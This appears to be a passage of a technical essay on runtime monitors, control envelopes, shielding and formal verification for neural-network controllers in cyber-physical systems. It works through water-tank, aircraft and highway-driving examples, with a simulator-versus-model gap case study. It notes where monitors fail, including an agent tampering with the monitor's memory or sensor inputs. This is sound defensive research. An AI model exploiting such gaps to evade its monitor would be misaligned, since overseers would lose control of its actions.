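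Suppose that any value of 1 or more is harmful, and give the algorithm a quantity that is always zero. It samples the quantity and its rates of change at finitely many times, gets only zeros and correctly answers "safe". Another quantity can give the same zeros at all those times but rise to 2 somewhere between them. For example, if the algorithm samples the value and slope at times 0 and 1, the polynomial 32t²(1 − t)² gives the same data and reaches 2 halfway. The algorithm answers "safe" again, this time wrongly. Such a polynomial exists for every finite list of samples, so every algorithm of this kind fails on some input.

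A runtime monitor is in a worse position than this algorithm, because it can look neither ahead nor back at a moment it missed.

The algorithm lacks a limit on how fast the quantity can change. If the water in a 10-litre tank cannot rise faster than 0.5 litres per second, a reading of 9.5 litres guarantees that the tank will not overflow within the next second. Platzer and Clarke prove that knowing such a limit makes the problem solvable. The engineer has to know the limit's value. Knowing only that some limit exists rules out nothing, because the polynomial above also has a maximum rate of change between times 0 and 1.

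They also prove that if very fast changes are sufficiently unlikely, the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks towards zero as the samples get denser. This replaces the limit on the rate of change with an assumption about how likely different environments are, which the samples cannot establish either.

Mitsch and Platzer conclude that ModelPlex can guarantee safety only with a deviation bound, an assumed maximum difference between the real environment and the plant model. Without one, the monitors still detect mismatches at the sampling points, but the fallback action is only a best effort to limit the damage.

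### A monitor that looks ahead

With a deviation bound, a monitor can test an action before the system carries it out. The prediction monitor checks that the action stays safe until the next decision even if the environment deviates from the model by the stated amount. To derive it for the tank, the engineer replaces the exact equation x′ = f with a range of possible rates, where δ is the deviation bound:

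f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, as long as x ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε

Call this looser plant α_δ. The condition to check is

χₚ = ⟨α_ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H ∧ [α_δ]J)

It means that the verified controller could have made this decision, that the plant can start from the resulting state, and that the invariant J holds after every run of the looser plant. The formula needs both kinds of bracket because one possible run of the controller is enough to explain the decision, but safety requires J to hold whatever the environment might do.

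Theorem 3 of ModelPlex states what follows, with ν and ν̃ again the states before and after a control decision:

if ν satisfies J and the pair (ν, ν̃) satisfies χₚ, then every state that α_δ can reach from ν̃ satisfies J

Because the looser plant may stop at any time up to ε, the theorem also covers the moments between samples, which no sensor observes.

For the tank, the condition limits the inflow to (m − x)/ε − δ. With a level of 9.5 litres, a decision every second and a deviation bound of 0.2 litres per second, the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 litres per second. The rain of 0.1 litres per second that made the tank overflow under the controller monitor alone no longer does so, because the level reaches at most 9.9 litres by the next decision.

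Now suppose the rain adds 0.4 litres per second. The chosen inflow of 0.3 passes both the controller monitor and the prediction monitor, and one second later the level has reached 10.2 litres. The model monitor's check fails at that sample, but the tank has already overflowed. The theorem is still true, because it does not cover a deviation of 0.4.

Mitsch and Platzer use the exact plant for the main safety proof and the looser one only for prediction. This makes the looser plant easier to handle, because its proof covers only one interval rather than an endless series of rounds. The monitor also takes the chosen action into account. Otherwise it would have to ensure safety for every flow the controller might have chosen, and would intervene far more often.

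In 2016 there was little evidence that engineers could derive such monitors. Mitsch and Platzer produced one, for the water tank. It has 43 operators, and 31 of the 135 proof steps needed manual work in the older prover.

### What the fallback action takes for granted

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) defines a fallback control as any program whose decisions all pass the controller monitor. The fallback therefore lies inside the control envelope, so the original safety proof covers it.

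The fallback works well against a bad command, because the command never takes effect. The theorem for this case guarantees that the invariant holds if the environment then follows the plant model. An environment that departs from the model is harder to handle, because its effects can't be undone. The corresponding theorem has the fallback start from the last state that passed the monitor, before the departure, but a real system detects the departure only afterwards.

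The prediction monitor partly closes this gap. If it passed in the previous cycle and the deviation stayed within the bound, the invariant still holds when the model monitor's check fails. The fallback then starts from a state that the proof covers, but what happens next again depends on the plant model. For example, with exactly 10 litres in the tank, shutting the inlet is inside the envelope and keeps the level at 10 in the exact model, but if it is raining, the tank overflows.

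A fallback action therefore has to pass the prediction monitor too. For a deviation bound of 0.2 litres per second, it must drain at least that much from the full tank. The drain carries one litre per second, so it is sufficient for any deviation bound up to 1 litre per second. If the environment may add 1.5 litres per second, the level can rise by half a litre per second even with the drain fully open, and no control policy can keep the tank safe indefinitely.

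The deviation that triggers a fallback can also make the fallback less effective. A car travelling at 12 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres. If a wet road halves that deceleration, the car needs 24 metres. A monitor may correctly detect that the car is slowing less than the model predicts, but the fallback is to brake, and the model overestimates how quickly braking can stop the car.

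Some systems cannot simply stop. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a car could pull over and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, but a group of fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. It proposes flying all the aircraft in circles that do not intersect, which is safe until the fuel runs out and gives people time to intervene.

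Platzer and Clarke found that an evasive manoeuvre for aircraft was safe only under its original assumptions. In the roundabout manoeuvre, two aircraft on a collision course both turn and fly part of a circle around each other. Earlier work had verified it for aircraft whose paths cross at right angles. Platzer and Clarke used a model checker, a program that searches for unsafe behaviour, to test other angles and found a case where the aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles (roughly 3 metres) of each other, although the required separation was 5 miles. They proposed a modified manoeuvre in which the turn angle depends on the aircraft's relative position.

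### Checking only that recovery is possible

In the Simplex design, a decision module determines when to switch from an experimental or "advanced" controller to a trusted "baseline" controller that has a safety proof. The designer must work out in advance which states the baseline controller can still recover from. Standard methods do this when the dynamics and constraints are linear, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones.

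Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the verification work into the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup's safety. Black-box Simplex follows the second approach and checks the backup's plans during operation.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The baseline controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module tests the whole plan in a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and executes the first command. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the module executes the next command from its stored plan.

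Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a "permanently safe" plan and the decision module accepts only such plans, every state the system reaches is safe, whatever the two controllers do. A plan is permanently safe if the system can carry it out and then repeat its last command forever without leaving the admissible states, under every disturbance the model includes. The proof is a short induction, because the module replaces a permanently safe plan only with another one.

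Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI have adopted this design because it seems to avoid verifying an advanced system over a long horizon. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the advanced controller needs checking only over a short horizon of at least two time steps, to confirm that the baseline controller could still recover. That is true of the advanced controller's own commands, but in the theorem a state is recoverable only if some plan starting there stays safe forever. Someone still has to establish that such a plan exists, either in a proof about the baseline controller or in the decision module's test.

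Both rely on a world model. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model, which they don't consider overly burdensome because traditional control theory assumes one too. Black-box Simplex removes the need to trust either controller, but its guarantee still fails if the environment does something the model excludes.

Their aircraft experiments illustrate both points. The baseline controller consisted of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. In a simulation with three F-16s, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Black-box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. That six-inch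 margin was enough because the same flight model moved the aircraft and supplied the decision module's predictions, but it would not be enough for real aircraft in wind.

A second experiment did allow for deviation. The module predicted the paths of seven robots with small random disturbances to their position and velocity at every step, and computed all the places they might reach in only about 2 milliseconds. However, the argument that the robots would never collide after the plan ended assumed that they would be moving apart in straight lines, and their paths might not stay straight if the disturbances continued.

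Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, accept that a model cannot be accurate everywhere and require accuracy only where recovery depends on it. They work with racing cars, which perform best at the limit of tyre grip, where models are least reliable. The driving controller needs no safety proof, but the recovery controller has one that covers a "tube" of states around a reference path. If the car switches to recovery anywhere inside the tube, its distance from the path, suitably measured, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt), where γ is a positive constant and t is the time since the switch. In the rain, the method repeatedly recovered a full-size autonomous racing car from an aggressive racing line.

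The proof also covers disturbances and model errors, although by Platzer and Clarke's argument these need some limit. It assumes that every state in the tube is safe, that the car can physically carry out the recovery commands and that the switch happens before the car leaves the tube. The system times the switch by predicting how the car will behave under both controllers. The driving controller therefore needs no certificate, but a poor prediction of what it will do could still make the switch too late.

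### Noisy sensors and hidden variables

The monitors discussed so far receive the true state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that plan with world models, warns that trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene and a response fast enough for the hazard all need separate evidence.

Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex in 2018 to sensors that may be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. Write y for the true value and ŷ for the reading. Since the monitor cannot test y itself, it tests whether any possible true value would explain the readings:

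χₘ = ∃y ∈ [ŷ − Δ, ŷ + Δ] ⟨α⟩ ∃y⁺ Υ⁺

This means that the model could have produced the next reading from some true value within Δ of the earlier reading. The monitor handles imprecise actuators similarly. If a valve delivers slightly more or less than the commanded flow, the monitor checks whether some flow within the stated tolerance explains the change in level.

Suppose the tank's sensor reads 9.5 litres, with an error of at most 0.1. The true level is then between 9.4 and 9.6. If the controller lets in 0.2 litres over the next second, the model predicts a level between 9.6 and 9.8, so any reading between 9.5 and 9.9 passes.

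A passed check establishes only that some safe history fits the readings, and the actual history may be different. To guarantee that the actual tank is safe, the controller has to be safe for every level consistent with the readings. Mitsch and Platzer require that if all levels within Δ of the current reading satisfy the invariant, all levels within Δ of the next reading will too. In the example, the level could be 9.6 now and 9.6 + f after a second. The next reading could be 0.1 above that, and the monitor would then have to allow for a level another 0.1 higher. The inflow f can therefore be at most 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a perfect sensor. With such a controller, a passed check proves that the true level is safe at the time of the reading, as long as the sensor error is at most Δ.

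The check can still miss a slow departure from the model. Each comparison allows a discrepancy of up to 2Δ, and these discrepancies can add up. After n passed checks, the true value may be as much as 2Δ(n + 1) away from what the model predicted at the start. For the tank, that is 2.2 litres after ten checks.

Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is for the monitor to keep track of which speeds earlier readings have ruled out. In their example, an aircraft must avoid another flying at constant speed, which it measures with an error of at most 0.1. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Consecutive readings differ by only 0.08, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts them all. But the first reading puts the speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second and third narrow this to between 0.56 and 0.60. The fourth requires at least 0.64. No constant speed fits all four, so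 the check fails. The monitor needs to store only the two ends of the current range.

In simulations with random disturbances and noisy sensors, 94% of the steps that passed the tank's monitor were consistent with the model, and the monitor passed 93% of all consistent steps. For train control, the figures were 100% and 98%. Noise can also make monitors much larger. The ground robot's monitor had 275 operators in the version for imprecise actuators and 10,980 in the version for noisy sensors, partly because the software stopped simplifying it after two minutes.

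All these results assume that the sensors meet their specification. Suppose the sensors on two 10-litre tanks both read 8.9 litres, but one is accurate and the other always reads a litre too low, so its tank holds 9.9 litres. The readings have been identical so far and have risen exactly as the model predicted, so a monitor that receives only the readings must treat the tanks alike. If it permits an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, then after one second the first tank holds a safe 9.4 litres and the second has overflowed. The readings start to differ only when the second tank is full and its reading stops rising at 9.0.

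Platzer and Clarke's argument applies here too, with a hidden fault in place of a hidden moment. If two possible worlds produce the same readings until the harm occurs, every monitor acts the same way in both. It can avoid the harm only if the same action is safe in both worlds, which here would mean keeping the inflow to 0.1 litres per second whenever the sensor reads 8.9. Adding a second sensor can help where better reasoning about the readings cannot, because the second sensor may give different readings in the two worlds. Mitsch and Platzer mention combining sensors as a way to detect faults.

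The backup controller has to work from the same imperfect sensor readings. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee safety for the true state when the system has only an estimate of it. The designer must first find a backup controller that can keep the system within a safe set using sensor outputs alone.

### How large to make the bound

A tighter deviation bound lets the system do more but is more likely to be false. For the 10-litre tank with one decision per second, it is easy to calculate how much a looser bound restricts the system.

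| Deviation bound (litres per second) | Largest permitted flow at 9.5 litres (litres per second) | Level above which the tank must drain (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 9.4 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 9.0 |

A bound of 0.6 would have covered the disturbance of 0.4 that exceeded the bound of 0.2. But it also makes the fallback drain the tank whenever a controller would hold the level above 9.4 litres, even on dry days. At a bound of 1.0, a tenth of the tank is unusable, and at larger bounds the drain may not remove water fast enough.

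Mehmood and colleagues' simulation with four aircraft shows a similar tradeoff. The neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart but sent them on wide detours. Black-box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart on much straighter paths. The simulation matched the model exactly, so the extra distance was unnecessary there, but in real air traffic it would allow for some prediction error.

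Deciding more often reduces the capacity lost to a loose bound, because the environment has less time to deviate between decisions. If the tank's controller decides ten times per second, a bound of 0.6 takes up only 0.06 litres of capacity instead of 0.6. The sensors, computation and valves must all be fast enough to support this.

Engineers can also build the disturbances they expect into the main model, as with the leaking tank, so that ordinary imprecision does not trigger the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer give a version with a sensor error of up to u, a clock that may run slow by a fraction c, and a real flow of up to d times the commanded one. With xₛ for the sensor reading, the largest permitted inflow becomes

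(m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

This gives about 0.33 litres per second for a reading of 9.5 litres, a sensor error of 0.1 litres, a clock up to 10% slow and a flow up to 10% too high. If the model monitor's check still fails often, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model.

Operating records help to choose the bound and can show that it is too small, but not that it is large enough. A pipe could burst tomorrow even after a year without a deviation above 0.2 litres per second. The bound has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, such as the width of the pipe that feeds the tank.

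When the uncertainty is limited to a few fixed parameters, a system can start with a loose bound and tighten it as it learns. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that estimates the unknown parameters and uses certified limits on the estimation error to bound how far the backup controller's behaviour can differ from the prediction. The method still assumes that the true parameters lie in a known range and that the backup controller is safe for every value in it.

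## Guarantees that need no model of the agent

A safety proof must assume some limit on how far the environment departs from its model, but it needs no such limit for the agent, because a control envelope covers every agent that stays within it. This matters most for neural networks. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that copying a network verbatim into the formal model usually makes it infeasible to prove safety over unlimited time. He recommends putting a control envelope in the model and examining the network separately.

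The proof then applies to the network only if the network stays inside the envelope. An engineer can ensure this by overriding the network's unsafe actions, restricting its choice to safe ones, or proving before deployment that it never chooses an unsafe one. All three methods use the controller monitor that ModelPlex derives. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried all three on a simulated car in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

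### A control envelope for highway driving

The study answers a challenge from ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The challenge came with a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and neural networks trained to drive in it. The main requirement was that the controlled car never collide.

Prebet and colleagues model two cars in one lane. The controlled car is at position xₑ with speed vₑ, and the front car is at xₒ with speed vₒ. Both have length L, and neither reverses nor exceeds a top speed. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment to any value within its limits, so the model covers both a calm driver and one who slams on the brakes for no reason. The front car can brake with a deceleration of up to B. The controlled car is guaranteed a deceleration of only b, which may be less than B, and it makes a control decision at least every T seconds.

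The worst the front car can do is brake as hard as possible, in which case it travels another vₒ²/2B metres before it stops. The controlled car needs vₑ²/2b metres. A collision is therefore avoidable if the cars do not already overlap and

xₑ + vₑ²/2b + L < xₒ + vₒ²/2B

This is the invariant, apart from some bookkeeping for the time since the last decision. In any state that satisfies it, the controlled car may brake. It may choose another acceleration a only if it could still brake in time one interval later:

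xₑ + vₑT + aT²/2 + (vₑ + aT)²/2b + L < xₒ + vₒ²/2B

A separate case covers a car that would stop within the interval. The condition has the same form as the one for the train that must stop before a fixed point, except that the obstacle also has a stopping distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, b is 4 and B is 5 metres per second squared, T is 1 second and L is 5 metres. The front car would stop after 40 metres and the controlled car after 50, so the invariant requires their centres to be more than 15 metres apart. The controlled car needs more than 35 metres to hold its speed for another second, and more than 65.6 metres to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared for that second. If the centres are 50 metres apart, it may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate.

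Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car which starts in the invariant and obeys this envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip. A second theorem covers the case where the controlled car is in front and accelerates to avoid a collision.

These theorems are about a controller that picks an acceleration. The network instead outputs three numbers, one each for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate", and the surrounding software carries out the action with the highest number. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller, α_NN, which picks any three numbers, translates them into an acceleration and keeps only the runs that pass the safety test. Then they proved a refinement:

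model(α_NN) ≤ (y₁ := ∗; y₂ := ∗; y₃ := ∗; model(α_ctrl))

Here model(α) is the two-car system with α as the controller, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three outputs. The formula means that every state the system can reach with the new controller is one it can also reach with the original. The assignments on the right are there only because the original model has no such outputs. The safety theorem covers every state the original can reach, so it also holds for the new controller without another proof about the cars' motion.

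The water tank's proof applies to a real tank through the same kind of inclusion. The refinement, however, relates two formal models, so a theorem prover can check it in advance.

### Overriding, restricting and verifying

Suppose the cars in the example are 50 metres apart, and the network ranks "accelerate" first, "idle" second and "brake" last. The controller monitor rejects acceleration. VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues' system, then substitutes the fallback action, so the car brakes. VeriPhy needs only the chosen action from the network.

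Shielding removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In the example, the network's best remaining action is "idle", so the car holds its speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this approach to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In one of its examples, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, the car never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded car. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for highway-env that enforces a distance of 20 metres. It took between 0.1 and 50 seconds to compute, depending on the number of lanes and whether the car could change its speed.

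Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), connected shielding to hybrid-systems proofs. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, first checks the last change of state with the model monitor. If the check passes, the agent must choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. If the check fails, the agent may choose any action, called "speculative" in the method's name, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified ones. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is safe, even during learning, if the agent observes the complete state and the environment behaves as the model describes after every permitted action.

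They tested the method on a simple cruise control, running policies trained for 100,000 steps from 12,848 states in which a crash was still avoidable. The policy trained without a shield crashed from 10,492 of them, while the shielded policy never crashed. But the shielded car fell so far behind that it lost the car in front from 12,375 states, and it followed steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for the unshielded policy. The shield rules out crashes, but whether the car follows steadily still depends on what it learns.

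A related drawback, according to Mitsch, is that shielding limits the agent to options that engineers have already verified. He suggests building the monitor into the reward during training so that the monitor has to intervene less often later.

The third method, VerSAILLE, examines the network before deployment. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, search for an input that satisfies

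J ∧ ¬χ꜀

where J is the invariant and χ꜀ the controller monitor. Such an input is a state that the safety proof covers, but in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope. If none exists, they prove

φ → [(α_g; α_plant)∗]ψ

where α_g is a hybrid program that computes exactly what the network computes. The search considers only single decisions and never simulates the car. Each decision inside the envelope leads to another state in the invariant, so the proof about single decisions extends to trips of any length.

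Ordinary tools for verifying neural networks cannot run this search, because they accept only linear conditions and the formula for braking distance contains a square. Teuber and colleagues wrote NCubeV, which encloses each curve between straight segments, splits the inputs into regions and passes each region to a linear tool. When the linear tool reports a violation, NCubeV checks it against the exact curve, since the violation may come from the approximation. NCubeV therefore neither misses violations nor reports false ones. If the network is unsafe, NCubeV can list every region of inputs that contains a violation.

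They applied it to networks with 270 neurons that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They considered eight cases, which differ in the advice the pilot received last, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The proof succeeded in two cases. In each of the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one example, the network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend, which causes a near collision six seconds later. The two successful proofs depend on the assumption of level flight, since a partial search that let the other aircraft climb or descend found unsafe advice in both cases.

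In the worst case, this analysis takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 neurons, and the first network in the highway study had 512. A large language model has billions of parameters. Overriding or restricting an agent takes the same amount of computation whatever the agent's size, because the monitor evaluates only the action.

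Where verification in advance is feasible, it needs no fallback action, and it works when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions that a shield could not try one by one. Mitsch also proposes combining the methods by using a monitor to guard the network in the regions where NCubeV found violations. But a proof about the network doesn't replace the model monitor, because the proof still relies on the plant model, and detecting that the road no longer fits that model takes a runtime check.

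### A network that passed its tests

Prebet and colleagues could not verify the networks that came with the challenge, because the simulator's "brake" command did not always slow the car. In the specification, braking slows a moving car, but as the simulator was configured, the command lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15, so the car accelerated. Likewise, the command to go faster could slow the car down.

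They switched the simulator to commands that set the acceleration directly and trained a new network. The network drove well, and it never crashed in 1,000 simulations that started from states in the invariant.

NCubeV then analysed the network for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions that contain unsafe decisions. An unsafe decision does not always lead to a crash, because the front car may not brake or the network may correct itself a second later. Prebet and colleagues used a representative input from each region to search for crashes in the simulator. They found 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. They found 3,593 crashes when they made the front car brake as in an emergency.

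The study also measured how the network performed with each runtime method. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 simulations, taken from the study's slides.

| Behaviour of the front car | Network alone | Unsafe actions overridden (VeriPhy) | Choice restricted (Justified Speculative Control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | 17.63, no crashes | 16.72, no crashes | 17.63, no crashes |
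| Emergency braking | 5.44, crashes in 99.6% of runs | 16.47, no crashes | 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, overriding reduced the reward by about 5%, while restricting did not reduce it, probably because a shielded car can hold its speed where VeriPhy makes it brake. The shielded car chose "idle" in 6.3% of its decisions, and the car under VeriPhy never did. With a braking front car, the two methods performed equally well. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, and both methods prevented those crashes.

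In the first row, the zero for the network alone is evidence only about the kind of traffic in the test. The protected versions, which also scored zero, have a theorem as well. It covers every front car within the model's limits, though its value depends on how well the simulator fits the model.

### Where the simulator and the model disagreed

The tests missed the dangerous behaviour because the simulator rarely produced the situations that reveal it. The simulator controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations for studying traffic jams, and these cars hardly ever brake hard. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to respond to hard braking. The network also trained only with full-power brakes, although the specification allows weaker ones. The simulator appears to start its runs from a small part of the permitted states, which would explain how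 1,000 ordinary tests could miss 538 crashes in ordinary traffic.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network under harsher conditions. They started 80% of the runs in the invariant and gave cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They used a much smaller network, with 32 neurons, to make verification easier, and they assumed that all cars brake equally well. When the front car braked, the network earned a reward of 16.08 and did not crash in 1,000 simulations.

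The network trained on emergencies was still unsafe. This time the analysis allowed for up to four cars ahead, and NCubeV returned 11,059 regions after 1.9 hours. Simulations started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. These totals can't be compared with the first network's because the setup had changed, but they show that training on emergencies had improved the network's typical behaviour without removing its failures, and that another 1,000 clean runs had again failed to reveal them.

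Some of these crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency braking, the cars collided even if the controlled car made an emergency stop, which should be safe according to the proof. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the speed as constant within each step. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 40 metres. Euler's method gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with a hundred. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the spurious collisions disappeared, while almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

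They call such discrepancies a "model2sim gap", after the better-known gap between simulators and reality. They conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, and they ask whether they should have written a different model for the original commands instead. The specification supported their choice here, but many systems have no such document, and on a real road developers can change only the model to make the two match.

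A mistake about what a command does can weaken a safeguard. For the same challenge, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built an enforcer for the original networks, described in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. It computes a safe distance with essentially the same braking formula, and if the car is closer than that, it replaces the network's action with the command "slower". They formally checked the enforcer's rules against the safety requirement. But Prebet and colleagues found that, in the original configuration, "slower" can leave the target speed above the current speed, so the enforcer's correction could make the car accelerate.

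Bombarda and colleagues do not guarantee that their enforcer always reaches a safe state, because it may observe the road too rarely or the safe distance may exceed the car's 200-metre detection range. For example, a car travelling at 40 metres per second that can rely on a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared needs 267 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 220 metres ahead, the enforcer is inactive because that car is out of range.

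### What the relaxed monitor no longer checks

Justified Speculative Control lifts the shield's restrictions when the model monitor's check fails. The simulator departed from the model so often that this would have left the network unprotected in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits in that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

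With this change, the shield still rejects every action outside the envelope, but it no longer checks, as the full model monitor does after every step, that the cars move as the plant model describes. Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that they do. The lack of crashes in the shielded simulations is therefore a good test result, but the theorem alone does not imply it when the simulator breaks that assumption.

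On a road, the full monitor could detect worn brakes several seconds before the invariant check does. Suppose the two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres apart, and worn brakes give the controlled car a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 4. Both cars now brake as hard as they can. After one second, the controlled car is travelling at 18 metres per second, although the model allows at most 16, so the full monitor's check fails. The invariant check passes after each of the first four seconds and fails after the fifth, when the car has 10 metres of free road left and needs 25 to stop.

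The earlier alarm would not have prevented this crash, since the car was already braking fully. But the full monitor would also have detected the worn brakes any earlier time the car braked, perhaps on an empty road with time to pull over. The invariant check would have missed them there, because it passes on an empty road however badly the brakes work.

As with the leaking tank, a better remedy would be to loosen the plant model so that it allows the harmless deviations, such as the rounding from the simulator's time steps. This would require a new safety proof, and the envelope would have to leave larger gaps between cars.

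### What the proof still assumes about the agent

A working monitor would keep the system equally safe whether the network selected actions to cause a crash or to avoid one. But the proof assumes some things about what the agent can do.

A guarantee of this kind assumes that the agent acts only through the actions in the model. The highway theorems cover one lane and three commands. If the network could also change lanes, it could pull out in front of a faster car, and the proof would have to include that car. Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer has a rule for moving to the right-hand lane when it is free. Since the simulator reports only cars ahead, the enforcer treats the lane as free even if a car is approaching from behind.

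The model already allows the front car any acceleration within its limits, so the proof does not need to treat the agent's influence on the other driver separately. The proof fails if the agent can change the limits the model assumes, for instance by overheating its own brakes until they deliver less than b.

The actions must also have the effects that the model assumes. VerSAILLE proves that the network picks "brake" when it should, and Prebet and colleagues state that their proof relies on other software to turn this choice into the right acceleration. The simulator's original configuration violated this assumption, and analyzing the network alone could not have revealed the violation.

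A runtime monitor adds the assumption that the agent cannot tamper with the monitor or its inputs. In the robot that Bohrer and colleagues built, the controller monitor requires d⁺ = d, so a decision must leave the recorded distance to the obstacle unchanged. This catches a controller that returns a false distance with its chosen speed, but not one that writes to the monitor's memory or interferes with the sensor before the reading arrives. The assumption holds for a network that only outputs three numbers, because it cannot do either.

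Finally, each decision has to arrive on time. At 36 metres apart, the controlled car in the example may hold its speed because it is due to decide again within a second. Suppose the front car brakes fully at once and the next decision takes a second and a half. The controlled car covers 30 metres before it starts to brake and would need another 50 to stop. Only 71 metres are available, so it crashes even though every action passed the monitor. A wrapper that brakes whenever the network misses its deadline removes the need to trust the network's speed. The wrapper must also run on time, but engineers can check its timing far more easily than the network's because it is a short program with a fixed amount of work per cycle.

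## Learning safely when several models might be true

A control envelope removes the need to model the agent, but its safety proof still relies on the plant model. In Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer also proposed that once that model has failed, a learning agent should give up on efficiency and try to get back to states the model describes. Their later work gives the agent several candidate models and lets it rule out the wrong ones as it operates.

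### After the only model fails

Justified Speculative Control removes the shield after a check of the model fails. Its safety theorem does not cover that case, because the theorem assumes that the environment follows the model after every permitted action. This assumption includes states and actions that the agent has not tried yet, so even a long record of passed checks cannot prove that it holds.

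The guarantee ends with the first failed check and does not return when later checks pass. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 34 metres from an obstacle and needs 33.3 metres to stop. If something pushes it 2 metres forward, the model monitor's check fails once. The car then brakes as the model predicts and passes every further check, but it still hits the obstacle because the push left it only 32 metres in which to stop.

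Fulton and Platzer tested disturbances of this kind in their cruise-control simulation. The simulator had a 5% probability of moving the car 2 units closer to the car in front. After 100,000 training steps, the shielded policy crashed from 5 of the 12,848 starting states, and the injected faults caused all 5 crashes. The unshielded policy crashed from 10,561 of the starting states.

They also tried rewarding the agent, once it was outside the model, for moving closer to the states the model describes. This reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 3 to 2 at a disturbance rate of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These differences are small, and no theorem supports them.

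In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems), Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis cannot ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%, since it may still happen during a long drive. If each decision independently has a 5% chance of a disturbance, the chance of a hundred decisions without one is about 0.6%.

Returning to states the model covers can help after a brief disturbance. But if a car's brakes are worn, the model is wrong every time the car brakes, and the agent needs a different model.

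### Changing a model together with its proof

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a set of candidate models, each with its own controller and safety proof. To avoid writing every proof from scratch, they use verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a safety formula and its KeYmaera X proof script, and returns a new formula with its own proof script.

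For example, a car that can brake at rate B must stop before a stationary obstacle, and the invariant in its proof script is that the obstacle is more than v²/2B away. One update adds a disturbance d, which is at most D, to the plant equation, so v′ = a becomes v′ = a + d. The disturbance can cancel part of the braking, so the car can now rely on a deceleration of only B − D. The update therefore also changes the distance in the invariant to v²/2(B − D) and tightens the controller's test for when it may accelerate, because the old test would let the car brake too late. At 20 metres per second, with B = 6 and D = 2, the required distance grows from 33 to 50 metres.

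Fulton and Platzer treat a model's differential equations differently from its controller. The equations are assumptions about the world, and data can lead to better ones. The controller follows from the equations and the safety property, so software can derive it and prove it correct.

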